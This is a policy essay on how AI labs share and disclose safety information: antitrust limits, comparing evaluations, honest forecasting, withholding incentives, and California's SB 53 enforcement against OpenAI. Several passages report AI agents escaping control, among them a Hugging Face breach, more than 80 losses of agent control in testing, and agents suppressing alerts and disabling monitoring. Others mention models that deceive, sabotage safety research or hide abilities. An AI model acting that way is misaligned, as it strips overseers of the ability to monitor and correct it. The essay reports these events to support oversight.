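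AI companies say uncertainty about antitrust law discourages them from collaborating on safety. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that clarity on antitrust "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, in *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*, asks the antitrust agencies for explicit safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

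Antitrust law has not stopped all sharing. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum about "adversarial distillation", in which outsiders use a model's answers to replicate it. The companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share, but they still exchanged information about a problem that threatened their own business. Legal uncertainty is therefore probably not the only reason they share less about their failures.

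The legal risk also depends on what labs exchange. They should be able to share why a safeguard failed fairly safely, particularly if they leave out customers and costs, because the cause has little to do with prices or output. Release dates, prices and plans for future models are much more sensitive, because competitors could use them to coordinate. An agreement to delay a dangerous model would be riskier still, even if safety were the only motive, because it directly restricts what the companies sell. If labs learned from each other's disclosures that they should all slow down, they might therefore need a government's help to do it together.

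## Whether test results and capability forecasts can be combined

Labs can probably exchange most safety test results without much antitrust risk, but they may not be able to combine them. If two labs each report that a model passed 50% of their cyberattack tests, neither learns much unless it knows what the other's tests involved. Forecasts are even harder to combine, because nobody can check a forecast when the lab makes it.

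### Why two labs' scores are hard to compare

An agent's overall success rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of the jobs its researchers give them in monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involve writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model. Suppose two labs use these agents for only these two kinds of work. If monitoring makes up four fifths of the tasks at the first lab and one fifth at the second, the agents succeed 68% of the time at the first lab and 36% at the second.

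A score also depends on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out what a model can do. The tester can write better instructions, allow more attempts, or supply tools such as a web browser. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted that by the start of 2026, general-purpose agents with little elicitation would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and the best agents would score 87%. A lab that wants to stay below one of its own danger thresholds therefore has a reason to put little effort into elicitation.

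Testers must also decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. A test with the safeguards off shows what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or bypassed its protections, while a test with them on shows roughly what an ordinary customer could do with it. Both results are useful, but averaging them would be meaningless.

The labels that developers attach to their results can be even less comparable than the scores. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites its "low" rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Because these ratings cover different risks, readers can't use them to tell which company's models are more dangerous.

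However, the same model could deserve both OpenAI's "Critical" label and Anthropic's "low" label. "Critical" describes what a model can do before any safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework reserved it for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Anthropic's "low" concerns a different danger and is an estimate of the risk that remains after considering how the models tend to behave and how the company guards against them.

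### Giving different models the same test

Labs can work around some of these differences by testing each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's released models, and both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published the results in August. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse.

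OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy and so made few false statements, while o3 answered more questions and got more wrong. Which model did better depends on how bad a false answer is compared with no answer, and two labs could easily disagree about that.

Both companies cautioned against reading the results as an exact comparison, partly because each knew its own models much better than the other's. A lab may also have used its tests while developing its own model, which would give that model an advantage.

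A government tester has less reason to favour one company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and lets models try to break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an early version of this test, a small network with weak defences. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved its hardest network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it.

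AISI tested all three OpenAI models on the same network with their safeguards disabled, so the improvement from one generation to the next is fairly clear. How the companies compare is unclear because AISI had not yet published results for other labs' models on the hardest network. It expects to test those models in future.

By then the test may have lost much of its value for ranking the best models. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do that about one time in twenty, and a model that could break into much harder networks would get the same score.

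METR had a similar difficulty with its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not find the limit of its ability. METR still had this problem in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

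### Putting different tests on one scale

Labs do not have to run identical tests if their tests overlap enough. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Its method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

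1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

and finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

The same method could link two labs' private tests. Suppose lab A's new model scores 50% on A's test, and lab B's new model scores 50% on B's. Both labs then run the same old public model, which scores 20% on A's test and 40% on B's. If *a* = 1 for both tests, A's model is 1.39 units more capable than the old one, and B's is 0.41 units more capable. A's model is well ahead of B's despite the equal scores, because A's test is harder.

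A disclosure law could therefore make results much easier to combine by requiring every lab to report how one or two reference models did on its private tests. The labs wouldn't have to reveal any questions. The tests would still have to measure roughly the same ability, since a reference model that was unusually good at A's kind of task would make A's test look easier than it is. The labs would also keep their own tests, which should limit the correlation between their errors.

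People can also confuse two versions of an index. Anthropic's variant of the Epoch AI index gives o3 a score of 149, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Epoch AI gives o3 about 147, with a confidence interval of 145.3 to 148.5. The gap is small compared with the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 on Anthropic's version, but anyone who mixed the two indices could mistake it for a couple of months of progress.

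Combining results can also hide what is happening at each lab. On Epoch AI's index, the best available models began improving about twice as fast in 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist split the data by company and found that the acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, but only in late 2025.

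According to nostalgebraist, each AI lab may have doubled its pace of progress once, when it began using reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale. Someone who saw only the industry's best scores might think that the pace had doubled twice. Looking at each lab separately could support a much less alarming forecast, so a regulator that combines labs' results should also keep the separate ones.

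Outsiders can rarely test such explanations on unreleased models. METR published a chart of Anthropic's models that included some unnamed internal ones. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart in several ways and found that a jump from a new, larger type of model, followed by a moderate acceleration, also fit the data quite well. METR was not allowed to share most of the data that might have shown which explanation was right.

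### What OpenAI's own figures measure

Comparing a lab with its own past avoids many of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that, without help, the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

However, the tasks changed in the meantime. In a September post of the same name, OpenAI said that its researchers were handing over increasingly complex work. If so, the agents have improved more than the figures show. But researchers may also have learned which requests are hopeless and stopped making them, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. A rival could publish the same statistic, but its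 researchers would give its agents different work.

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss does not have this weakness, because OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Cunningham, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, where the slope changes most clearly. They left out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The second line falls 7.1 times as steeply as the first, which is the source of the "sevenfold" acceleration. The second line covers less than a year, so a few models largely determine its slope.

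The measurements themselves could be slightly off. A model predicts text in small pieces called tokens, and OpenAI changed how it splits text with GPT-4o. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, the second has a loss per token about 11% higher. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) says OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement. The post says this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that its sample was small.

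A larger problem is that loss ignores whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning. In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan compared several models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. These are the figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
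| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Someone who tracked only pretraining loss would have missed that gain and expected GPT-4.5 to beat o3. The sevenfold acceleration is therefore in pretraining, and overall capability may have sped up by much less.

### Why measurements pool better than predictions

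Measurements like these are flawed, but outsiders can check them. METR could reanalyse OpenAI's loss figures, and people were soon arguing about tokens. Nobody can check a forecast until its date arrives, and even then, whether it was right may depend on what the lab meant.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In its September post, OpenAI announced that it had succeeded. By "intern" it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Interns need supervision, so OpenAI's claim is defensible, but another company could have concluded from the same evidence that it had missed the goal.

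Sincere forecasts can also be badly wrong. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. This proved too cautious, as a year later Pachocki was reporting groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Numerical forecasts on a named test are easier to judge. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026, but Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest at the time, had scored about 81%. Pimpale and colleagues had published their method, so other researchers could look for the reason for the gap.

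A lab may also slant its forecasts on purpose. It might tell investors that a valuable capability will arrive soon and tell regulators that a dangerous one is far away, even when they are the same capability. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a listener can learn from such "cheap talk", meaning messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener can't verify.

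Suppose a lab knows when its models will reach a dangerous capability, and the regulator knows only that any date in the next 100 weeks is equally likely. The regulator wants its defences ready on the right date. The lab wants them ready 10 weeks later, because the defences will restrict its business. If the regulator believed whatever date the lab gave, the lab would always add 10 weeks, so the regulator can't trust an exact date.

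The lab can still credibly say whether the date falls before or after week 30. The regulator then prepares for the middle of the range the lab reports, which is week 15 for "before" and week 65 for "after". A lab whose true date is week 30 wants the regulator to prepare for week 40, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two answers. A lab with an earlier date prefers to say "before", and one with a later date prefers to say "after", so the lab tells the truth in either case.

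This cuts the regulator's typical error from about 29 weeks to about 18. If the lab wanted a delay of only 2 weeks, it could credibly name one of five ranges, and the error would fall to about 8 weeks. If it wanted a delay of 25 weeks or more, the regulator could learn nothing from what it said. Averaging vague forecasts from several labs with the same motive would not remove the vagueness.

Publishing a forecast can make it more honest. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a speaker may be more believable in public than in private when it has reasons to mislead its listeners in opposite directions. Suppose a lab wants investors to expect a capability 10 weeks earlier than the lab does, and regulators to expect it 10 weeks later. If it cares equally about both, it does best by publishing the date it actually expects. A company raising a lot of money probably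 cares more about investors, so its public forecasts may be too early. Published forecasts would also give rivals information about the race they are in.

A regulator could instead make misleading forecasts costly. It could ask for the probability that a model will pass a certain test by a certain date, then charge the lab a penalty of *k* times the squared error. A lab that forecasts 70% pays 0.09*k* if the model passes and 0.49*k* if it doesn't. If the lab has no other motive, its expected penalty is lowest when it reports its true belief *p*. If it gains *g* for each unit by which it lowers the forecast, it will report

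*p* − *g*/(2*k*)

The distortion therefore shrinks as the penalty grows. But a penalty large enough to outweigh the value of avoiding regulation might be hard to enact, and a lab could also change the outcome by delaying a training run.

### When people rely too much on one forecast

An honest forecast can do harm if people give it too much weight. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Morris and Shin considered people who want to act on the truth but also to do what everyone else is doing. Investors are often in this position, and so is a lab that doesn't want to be the only one slowing down.

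Each person has some private information and sees a public signal, such as a published forecast. The public signal has precision *α* and the private information has precision *β*, where precision is one divided by the error variance. The number *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching others. They give the public signal a weight of

*α* / [*α* + (1 − *r*)*β*]

and their private information the rest. At *r* = 0 this is the most accurate combination. As *r* rises, they lean more on the public signal, because everyone else has seen it too. The average squared error of their actions is

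[*α* + (1 − *r*)²*β*] / [*α* + (1 − *r*)*β*]²

The table gives some results for *r* = 0.75 and *β* = 1.

| Precision of the public signal | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.18 |

In the second row, people give the public signal 33% of the weight when they should give it 11%, and they end up further from the truth than if nobody had published anything.

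Svensson (2006), a comment on the paper, argued that the result mostly supports openness, though many economists had taken it as an argument against. Making a public signal more precise does harm only if the signal is less than one eighth as precise as people's private information, and for most values of *r* the limit is lower. A public signal at least as precise as the private information is always better than none.

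Svensson's reply seems right for most people who would read a lab's forecast. Governments and investors know little about what a lab will build next, so even a rough forecast is probably better than their own information. Rival labs are more likely to be an exception. A lab with its own good data might still plan around OpenAI's vaguer forecast because its investors and competitors do.

If labs adjust their forecasts towards one that has already been published, their errors become more correlated, and combining the forecasts adds less information. An agency could largely avoid this by collecting every lab's forecast before publishing any of them.

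### Proposals for publishing forecasts

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Ball, a policy analyst, made an early proposal in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wanted labs to tell the public when they first observe a major new capability in a model, even one still in development. This would give people earlier warning than a report at release, and an observation leaves less room for spin than a prediction. But each lab's safety plan would define which capabilities count, so two labs' announcements might not be comparable.

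In September 2026, OpenAI supported a related mandate, writing that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Evidence of rapid progress strengthens the case for such rules and appeals to investors, so neither wanting the rules nor wanting investment would lead OpenAI to understate its progress.

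When Pachocki published the loss record in November, he also proposed that each lab promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Cotra hoped that other companies would publish their figures too. Mowshowitz agreed, and did not think the first figures had to be comparable between labs, because each lab's own trend matters most at that stage.

Kaplan agreed with sharing data but not with relying on loss alone. A lab can change its loss by altering how it trains a model or formats the test, and has more reason to do so once loss determines what it may build. A limit on loss could also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and plans to share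 data with OpenAI and others.

These proposals mostly concern measurements, which labs can publish now and outsiders can check. If a law also required forecasts, it would be best for every lab to answer the same question about a test that someone else runs. For example, each lab could give the probability that its best internal model will break into a particular AISI network by a given date. AISI could later establish who was right, and until then a regulator could reasonably average the answers.

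## What firms withhold when disclosure is required

A regulator can combine labs' forecasts only if the labs submit them, and their test results only if the labs run the tests and report both good and bad results. A company may prefer strategic withholding, which means keeping information back, delaying it or making it vague because disclosure would harm the company. In theory, this should rarely benefit the company, even where no law forbids it.

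### Why silence should give a firm away

Grossman and Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Suppose firms' quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every firm stayed silent, buyers would pay 0.5, so any firm above 0.5 would do better to prove its quality. Buyers would then know that the remaining firms average 0.25, which gives every firm above 0.25 a reason to disclose too. In this process, which economists call unraveling, the average quality of the silent firms keeps halving until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing.

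If quality means safety, a lab that published no results from a test for dangerous behaviour would seem to have failed it. Customers who wanted safe models would then force labs to disclose their results, even without a regulator.

The argument holds only if buyers care about the information and draw the right conclusion from silence. A lab's customers may not care enough, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. People also tend to be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin ran an experiment in which some players could reveal or withhold a number that others had to guess. The guessers overestimated the withheld numbers, which made withholding profitable.

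### Why some firms stay silent anyway

Unraveling can also stop early when everyone is perfectly rational. Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, added a cost of disclosing, such as the business a firm loses when rivals read what it has published. Suppose that cost is 0.2. A firm of quality *t* then gets *t* − 0.2 if it discloses. If all firms below *t* stay silent, buyers value each of them at the average, *t*/2. The firm at the threshold gets the same either way, so

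*t* − 0.2 = *t*/2

which gives *t* = 0.4, twice the cost. Firms below 0.4 stay silent, and buyers value them at 0.2. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

Buyers still learn quite a lot in this example, because 60% of firms disclose and the rest are evidently below average. But buyers can't distinguish a firm at 0.35 from one at 0.05, the distinction that matters most to a regulator worried about catastrophes.

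Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, removed the cost and assumed that some firms have no information. A firm can prove what it knows, but it cannot prove that it knows nothing. Say half of firms are informed. The silent ones are then a mixture of uninformed firms, which average 0.5, and informed firms below some threshold *t*, which average *t*/2. Buyers value a silent firm at the average of this mixture, and an informed firm discloses only if its quality is higher than that. The threshold therefore satisfies

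*t* = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5*t* × *t*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5*t*)

The solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. About 29% of the silent firms are hiding a poor result, and buyers cannot tell which.

More generally, if a share *u* of firms is uninformed, the threshold is √*u*/(1 + √*u*). It falls to 0.24 when 10% of firms are uninformed and to 0.09 when 1% are. Bad firms can therefore hide less as buyers become more certain that every firm has the information. Outsiders lacked that certainty after the Hugging Face breach because they did not know which of the silent labs had searched their records.

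A mandate can push more firms to disclose by penalizing silence. In Verrecchia's example, an expected penalty of 0.1 for staying silent would lower the disclosure threshold from 0.4 to 0.2, and a penalty of 0.2, equal to the cost of disclosing, would make every firm disclose. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, so if the authorities catch one silent firm in ten, the fine has to be ten times the cost of disclosing for every firm to disclose.

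### How companies comply in other industries

Many clinical trial results went unreported under a US law whose large fines nobody imposed. The law, passed in 2007, requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of finishing. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) examined 13,327 trials that had ended between 2008 and 2012 and probably fell under the law. Sponsors had reported results for 13.4% of them within a year, and for 38.3% by September 2013.

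Those figures overstate the lawbreaking, because the law allows delays, for instance while a company seeks approval for a new drug. Anderson and colleagues estimated that 45% of industry-funded trials did not have to report. Companies reported 17% of their trials within a year, compared with 5.7% for academic sponsors and government sponsors outside the National Institutes of Health. So commercial secrecy was not the main obstacle, and many academics probably had little reason to do the paperwork.

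A regulation that took effect in January 2017 clarified who had to report and when. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) then followed 4,209 trials due under these rules and found that sponsors had reported 41% on time and 64% at all. The law allowed fines of about $10,000 a day, but the government had not fined anyone. The Food and Drug Administration sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed.

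Researchers could calculate these rates because sponsors must register a trial near its start, which lets outsiders see when results are missing. AI labs do not register their evaluations, so nobody outside the labs can count the ones whose results never appeared. A law could similarly require labs to tell the regulator which tests they will run before they run them.

A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule adopted in July 2023 is closer to AI incident reporting. It requires a listed American company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company itself makes that decision, and must do so without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

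The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 disclosures by 48 companies from about the first year of the rule. Companies made 78% of the disclosures within eight days of discovering the incident, but they described its material impact to investors in fewer than 10%. This is partly because a company often doesn't know the impact after a few days.

An unclear threshold can lead companies to report more than they have to. Under the new rule, Microsoft and several others reported incidents that they had not found to be material, presumably because they feared being late more than being embarrassed. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to file such reports under a different heading so that investors could pick out the material ones. AI developers have less to fear from reporting too little, because the other labs that would benefit from a warning generally can't sue over a misleading silence,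 as shareholders can.

### Thresholds, wording and redactions

A company can often avoid a disclosure duty by reading its threshold narrowly. OpenAI did not need to do this in the Hugging Face case, because the state said that the breach fell below the threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, thought Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's stricter earlier bill instead of vetoing it.

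Outsiders may not know which companies the law covers. SB 53 applies to companies that use more than a certain amount of computation in training, but companies seldom publish how much they use. As of late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only two frontier developers from public information, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. Other companies had very probably exceeded the threshold, but outsiders could not show that the law required any of them to report publicly.

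Vague wording is harder to police than a missing document. In October 2024, the SEC fined four companies a total of about $7 million for how they had described intrusions linked to the 2020 hack of the software company SolarWinds. One, Unisys, had called its cybersecurity risks hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions. Another, Avaya, had disclosed that an intruder accessed a limited number of emails, but not that the intruder also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC could make its case because it obtained the companies' internal records and compared them with what they had told investors.

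When a company redacts part of a safety report, it may be protecting a trade secret or hiding something embarrassing, and readers can't tell which. Redaction therefore gives the company an innocent explanation for a gap, as possible ignorance does in Dye's model. In *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (2022), Bao, Kim and Su studied companies that asked the SEC to let them keep parts of their contracts confidential. The rules allowed this for details that were not material and would cause commercial harm if disclosed. Companies whose managers probably had private bad news made more of these requests, and such companies later performed worse. The researchers inferred the bad news from unusual bets against the companies' shares, so the evidence is indirect.

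Someone who reads the unredacted text can tell whether a company removed a passage to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment. This is the main advantage of Europe's full reports to regulators and of the auditors Illinois will require, even if neither the regulators nor the auditors can tell the public what was removed. California requires companies to keep the unredacted text, but this is useful only if an official eventually obtains it.

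### When it is safer not to test

A company that has not run a test has no result to disclose. American law, for example, requires people selling an older house to tell the buyer about any lead paint they know of, but does not require them to look for it. A seller who never tests the walls can therefore honestly say they don't know whether there is any.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, showed that a duty to disclose test results can reduce testing. Suppose the same firms, with quality between 0 and 1, can learn their quality only by paying 0.05 for a test.

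If disclosure is voluntary, every firm tests and, by the unraveling argument, discloses its result. Suppose that no firm tested, so buyers valued each at 0.5. A firm that tested secretly would have a 50% chance of finding that its quality was above 0.5, and in that case would gain 0.25 on average by disclosing it. If the result was bad, it could keep quiet and still get 0.5. Testing would thus be worth 0.125, more than it costs. As more firms test, buyers grow more suspicious of the silent ones, and the gain from testing rises.

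Now suppose the law makes firms disclose any test they run, and buyers believe that a firm reporting no test has run none. An untested firm gets 0.5. A firm that tests also gets 0.5 on average, because it must disclose bad results as well as good ones, but it pays 0.05 for the test. So no firm tests, and buyers know less than they did before the mandate.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, conclude that mandatory disclosure is better for the information firms already have, since consumers can use it. But firms gather more information when they may withhold bad results, so voluntary disclosure can be better overall. The difference between the two rules disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product does, whether or not it was careless. Consumers are then compensated for any harm, so a bad test result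 does not deter them from buying.

These theoretical models leave out most of the reasons an AI lab tests its systems. A lab wants to fix faults before customers find them, and it needs to know what it is selling. A large developer that has published a framework would also find it awkward to drop a whole category of test. The incentive not to test probably matters more for optional tests that could produce alarming results, such as an expensive attempt to find out whether an internal model can sabotage its own monitoring. A lab's lawyers can reasonably question whether it should create a record of those results.

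A law can remove the incentive to avoid testing by requiring companies to run tests as well as disclose the results. Drug regulators refuse approval without trials, so a company can't profit by staying ignorant of a drug's risks. Strict liability could also help, although it works poorly for a disaster whose cost exceeds everything the company owns.

Some information is not available yet. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, warn that disclosure rules may call for information nobody can collect, and that agencies need technical expertise to verify what they receive. A lab may therefore give a vague answer because the science is immature, and a regulator without that expertise could not tell whether the lab was being evasive.

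### What AI developers have left out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on what they tell the public about their models, including how they build them and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

The two years are not fully comparable, because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) changed some of the questions and added companies. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that xAI and the image company Midjourney both scored only 14 and shared nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. But the other eleven companies still average only about 45, so these two do not explain the whole decline.

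For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven of the thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six, among them Anthropic and xAI. Companies that sell only to other businesses were much more open, especially about how they build their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. This fits the unraveling argument quite well, because business customers can demand answers before they sign a contract.

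The index mostly covers the time before SB 53, when safety reports were voluntary and some came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on the model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

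A large developer that did the same today could be breaking California law, which requires the report by the time of release and sets its own definition of a frontier model. Calling the model "experimental" might still help a little, because the law exempts access given mainly for development or evaluation, but that exemption would be hard to justify for a model that anyone can use.

xAI has also gone to court against a different California disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that the company calls this a forced disclosure of trade secrets and a violation of free speech. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page from an advocacy group that supports the law, says that Anthropic and OpenAI were working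 to comply, and that it expected an appeals court to rule later in 2026. The case is not about safety reports, but a broad ruling for xAI would give companies an argument against those too.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level, in case the model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have applied them.

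OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for a long time. It said its tests and experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the model's safety report had clarified the wording. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

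Critics were not satisfied. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the text was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have fixed any ambiguity before the release. It also argued that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

OpenAI may always have intended this interpretation, but it wrote the rule, decided what the rule meant and chose the tests that showed the rule did not apply. SB 53 lets a company write its own rule and has no routine check on how the company interprets it or which tests it chooses. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains that a company could promise almost nothing in its framework, or drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports,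 tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to its press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, the office sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

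The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI had recently told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

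OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. In Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri described an "extensive and transparent effort" that included detailed technical and independent reports. He said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major lab had identified, and that the company would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

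The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counts as a loss of control, and some of the cases may have been trivial. But SB 53 does not cover most losses of control that injure nobody, so a lab could have dozens of them without having to file an incident report with the state. The number came to light only through an investigation. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends SB 53 as a first step towards better evidence but says California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

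The lawsuit may also make labs more reluctant to volunteer information. Newsday reported that Bonta noted OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. In Verrecchia's terms, the cost of disclosure rises when what a company discloses becomes evidence against it. Yet Bonta also complained about what OpenAI had not disclosed, so withholding information carried a legal risk too. A rule that treated promptly reported near misses more leniently than concealed ones would encourage labs to report them.

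### Employees as a check

Employees know whether their company ran a test and what it found, so they can expose a company that pretends not to know. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

In 82% of cases where the employee who revealed a fraud was named, the employee said the company had fired them, forced them out or changed their job. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries.

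SB 53 offers no such reward, but it protects people who report. According to LawAI, any employee can tell the authorities about a suspected violation of the Act, such as a false statement about risk or an incident the company failed to report. Large developers must also give staff who work on critical safety incidents an anonymous channel for reporting internally, update the person who reported every month, and brief the board on reports every quarter. If such an employee sues over retaliation, the law can shift the burden of proof to the company.

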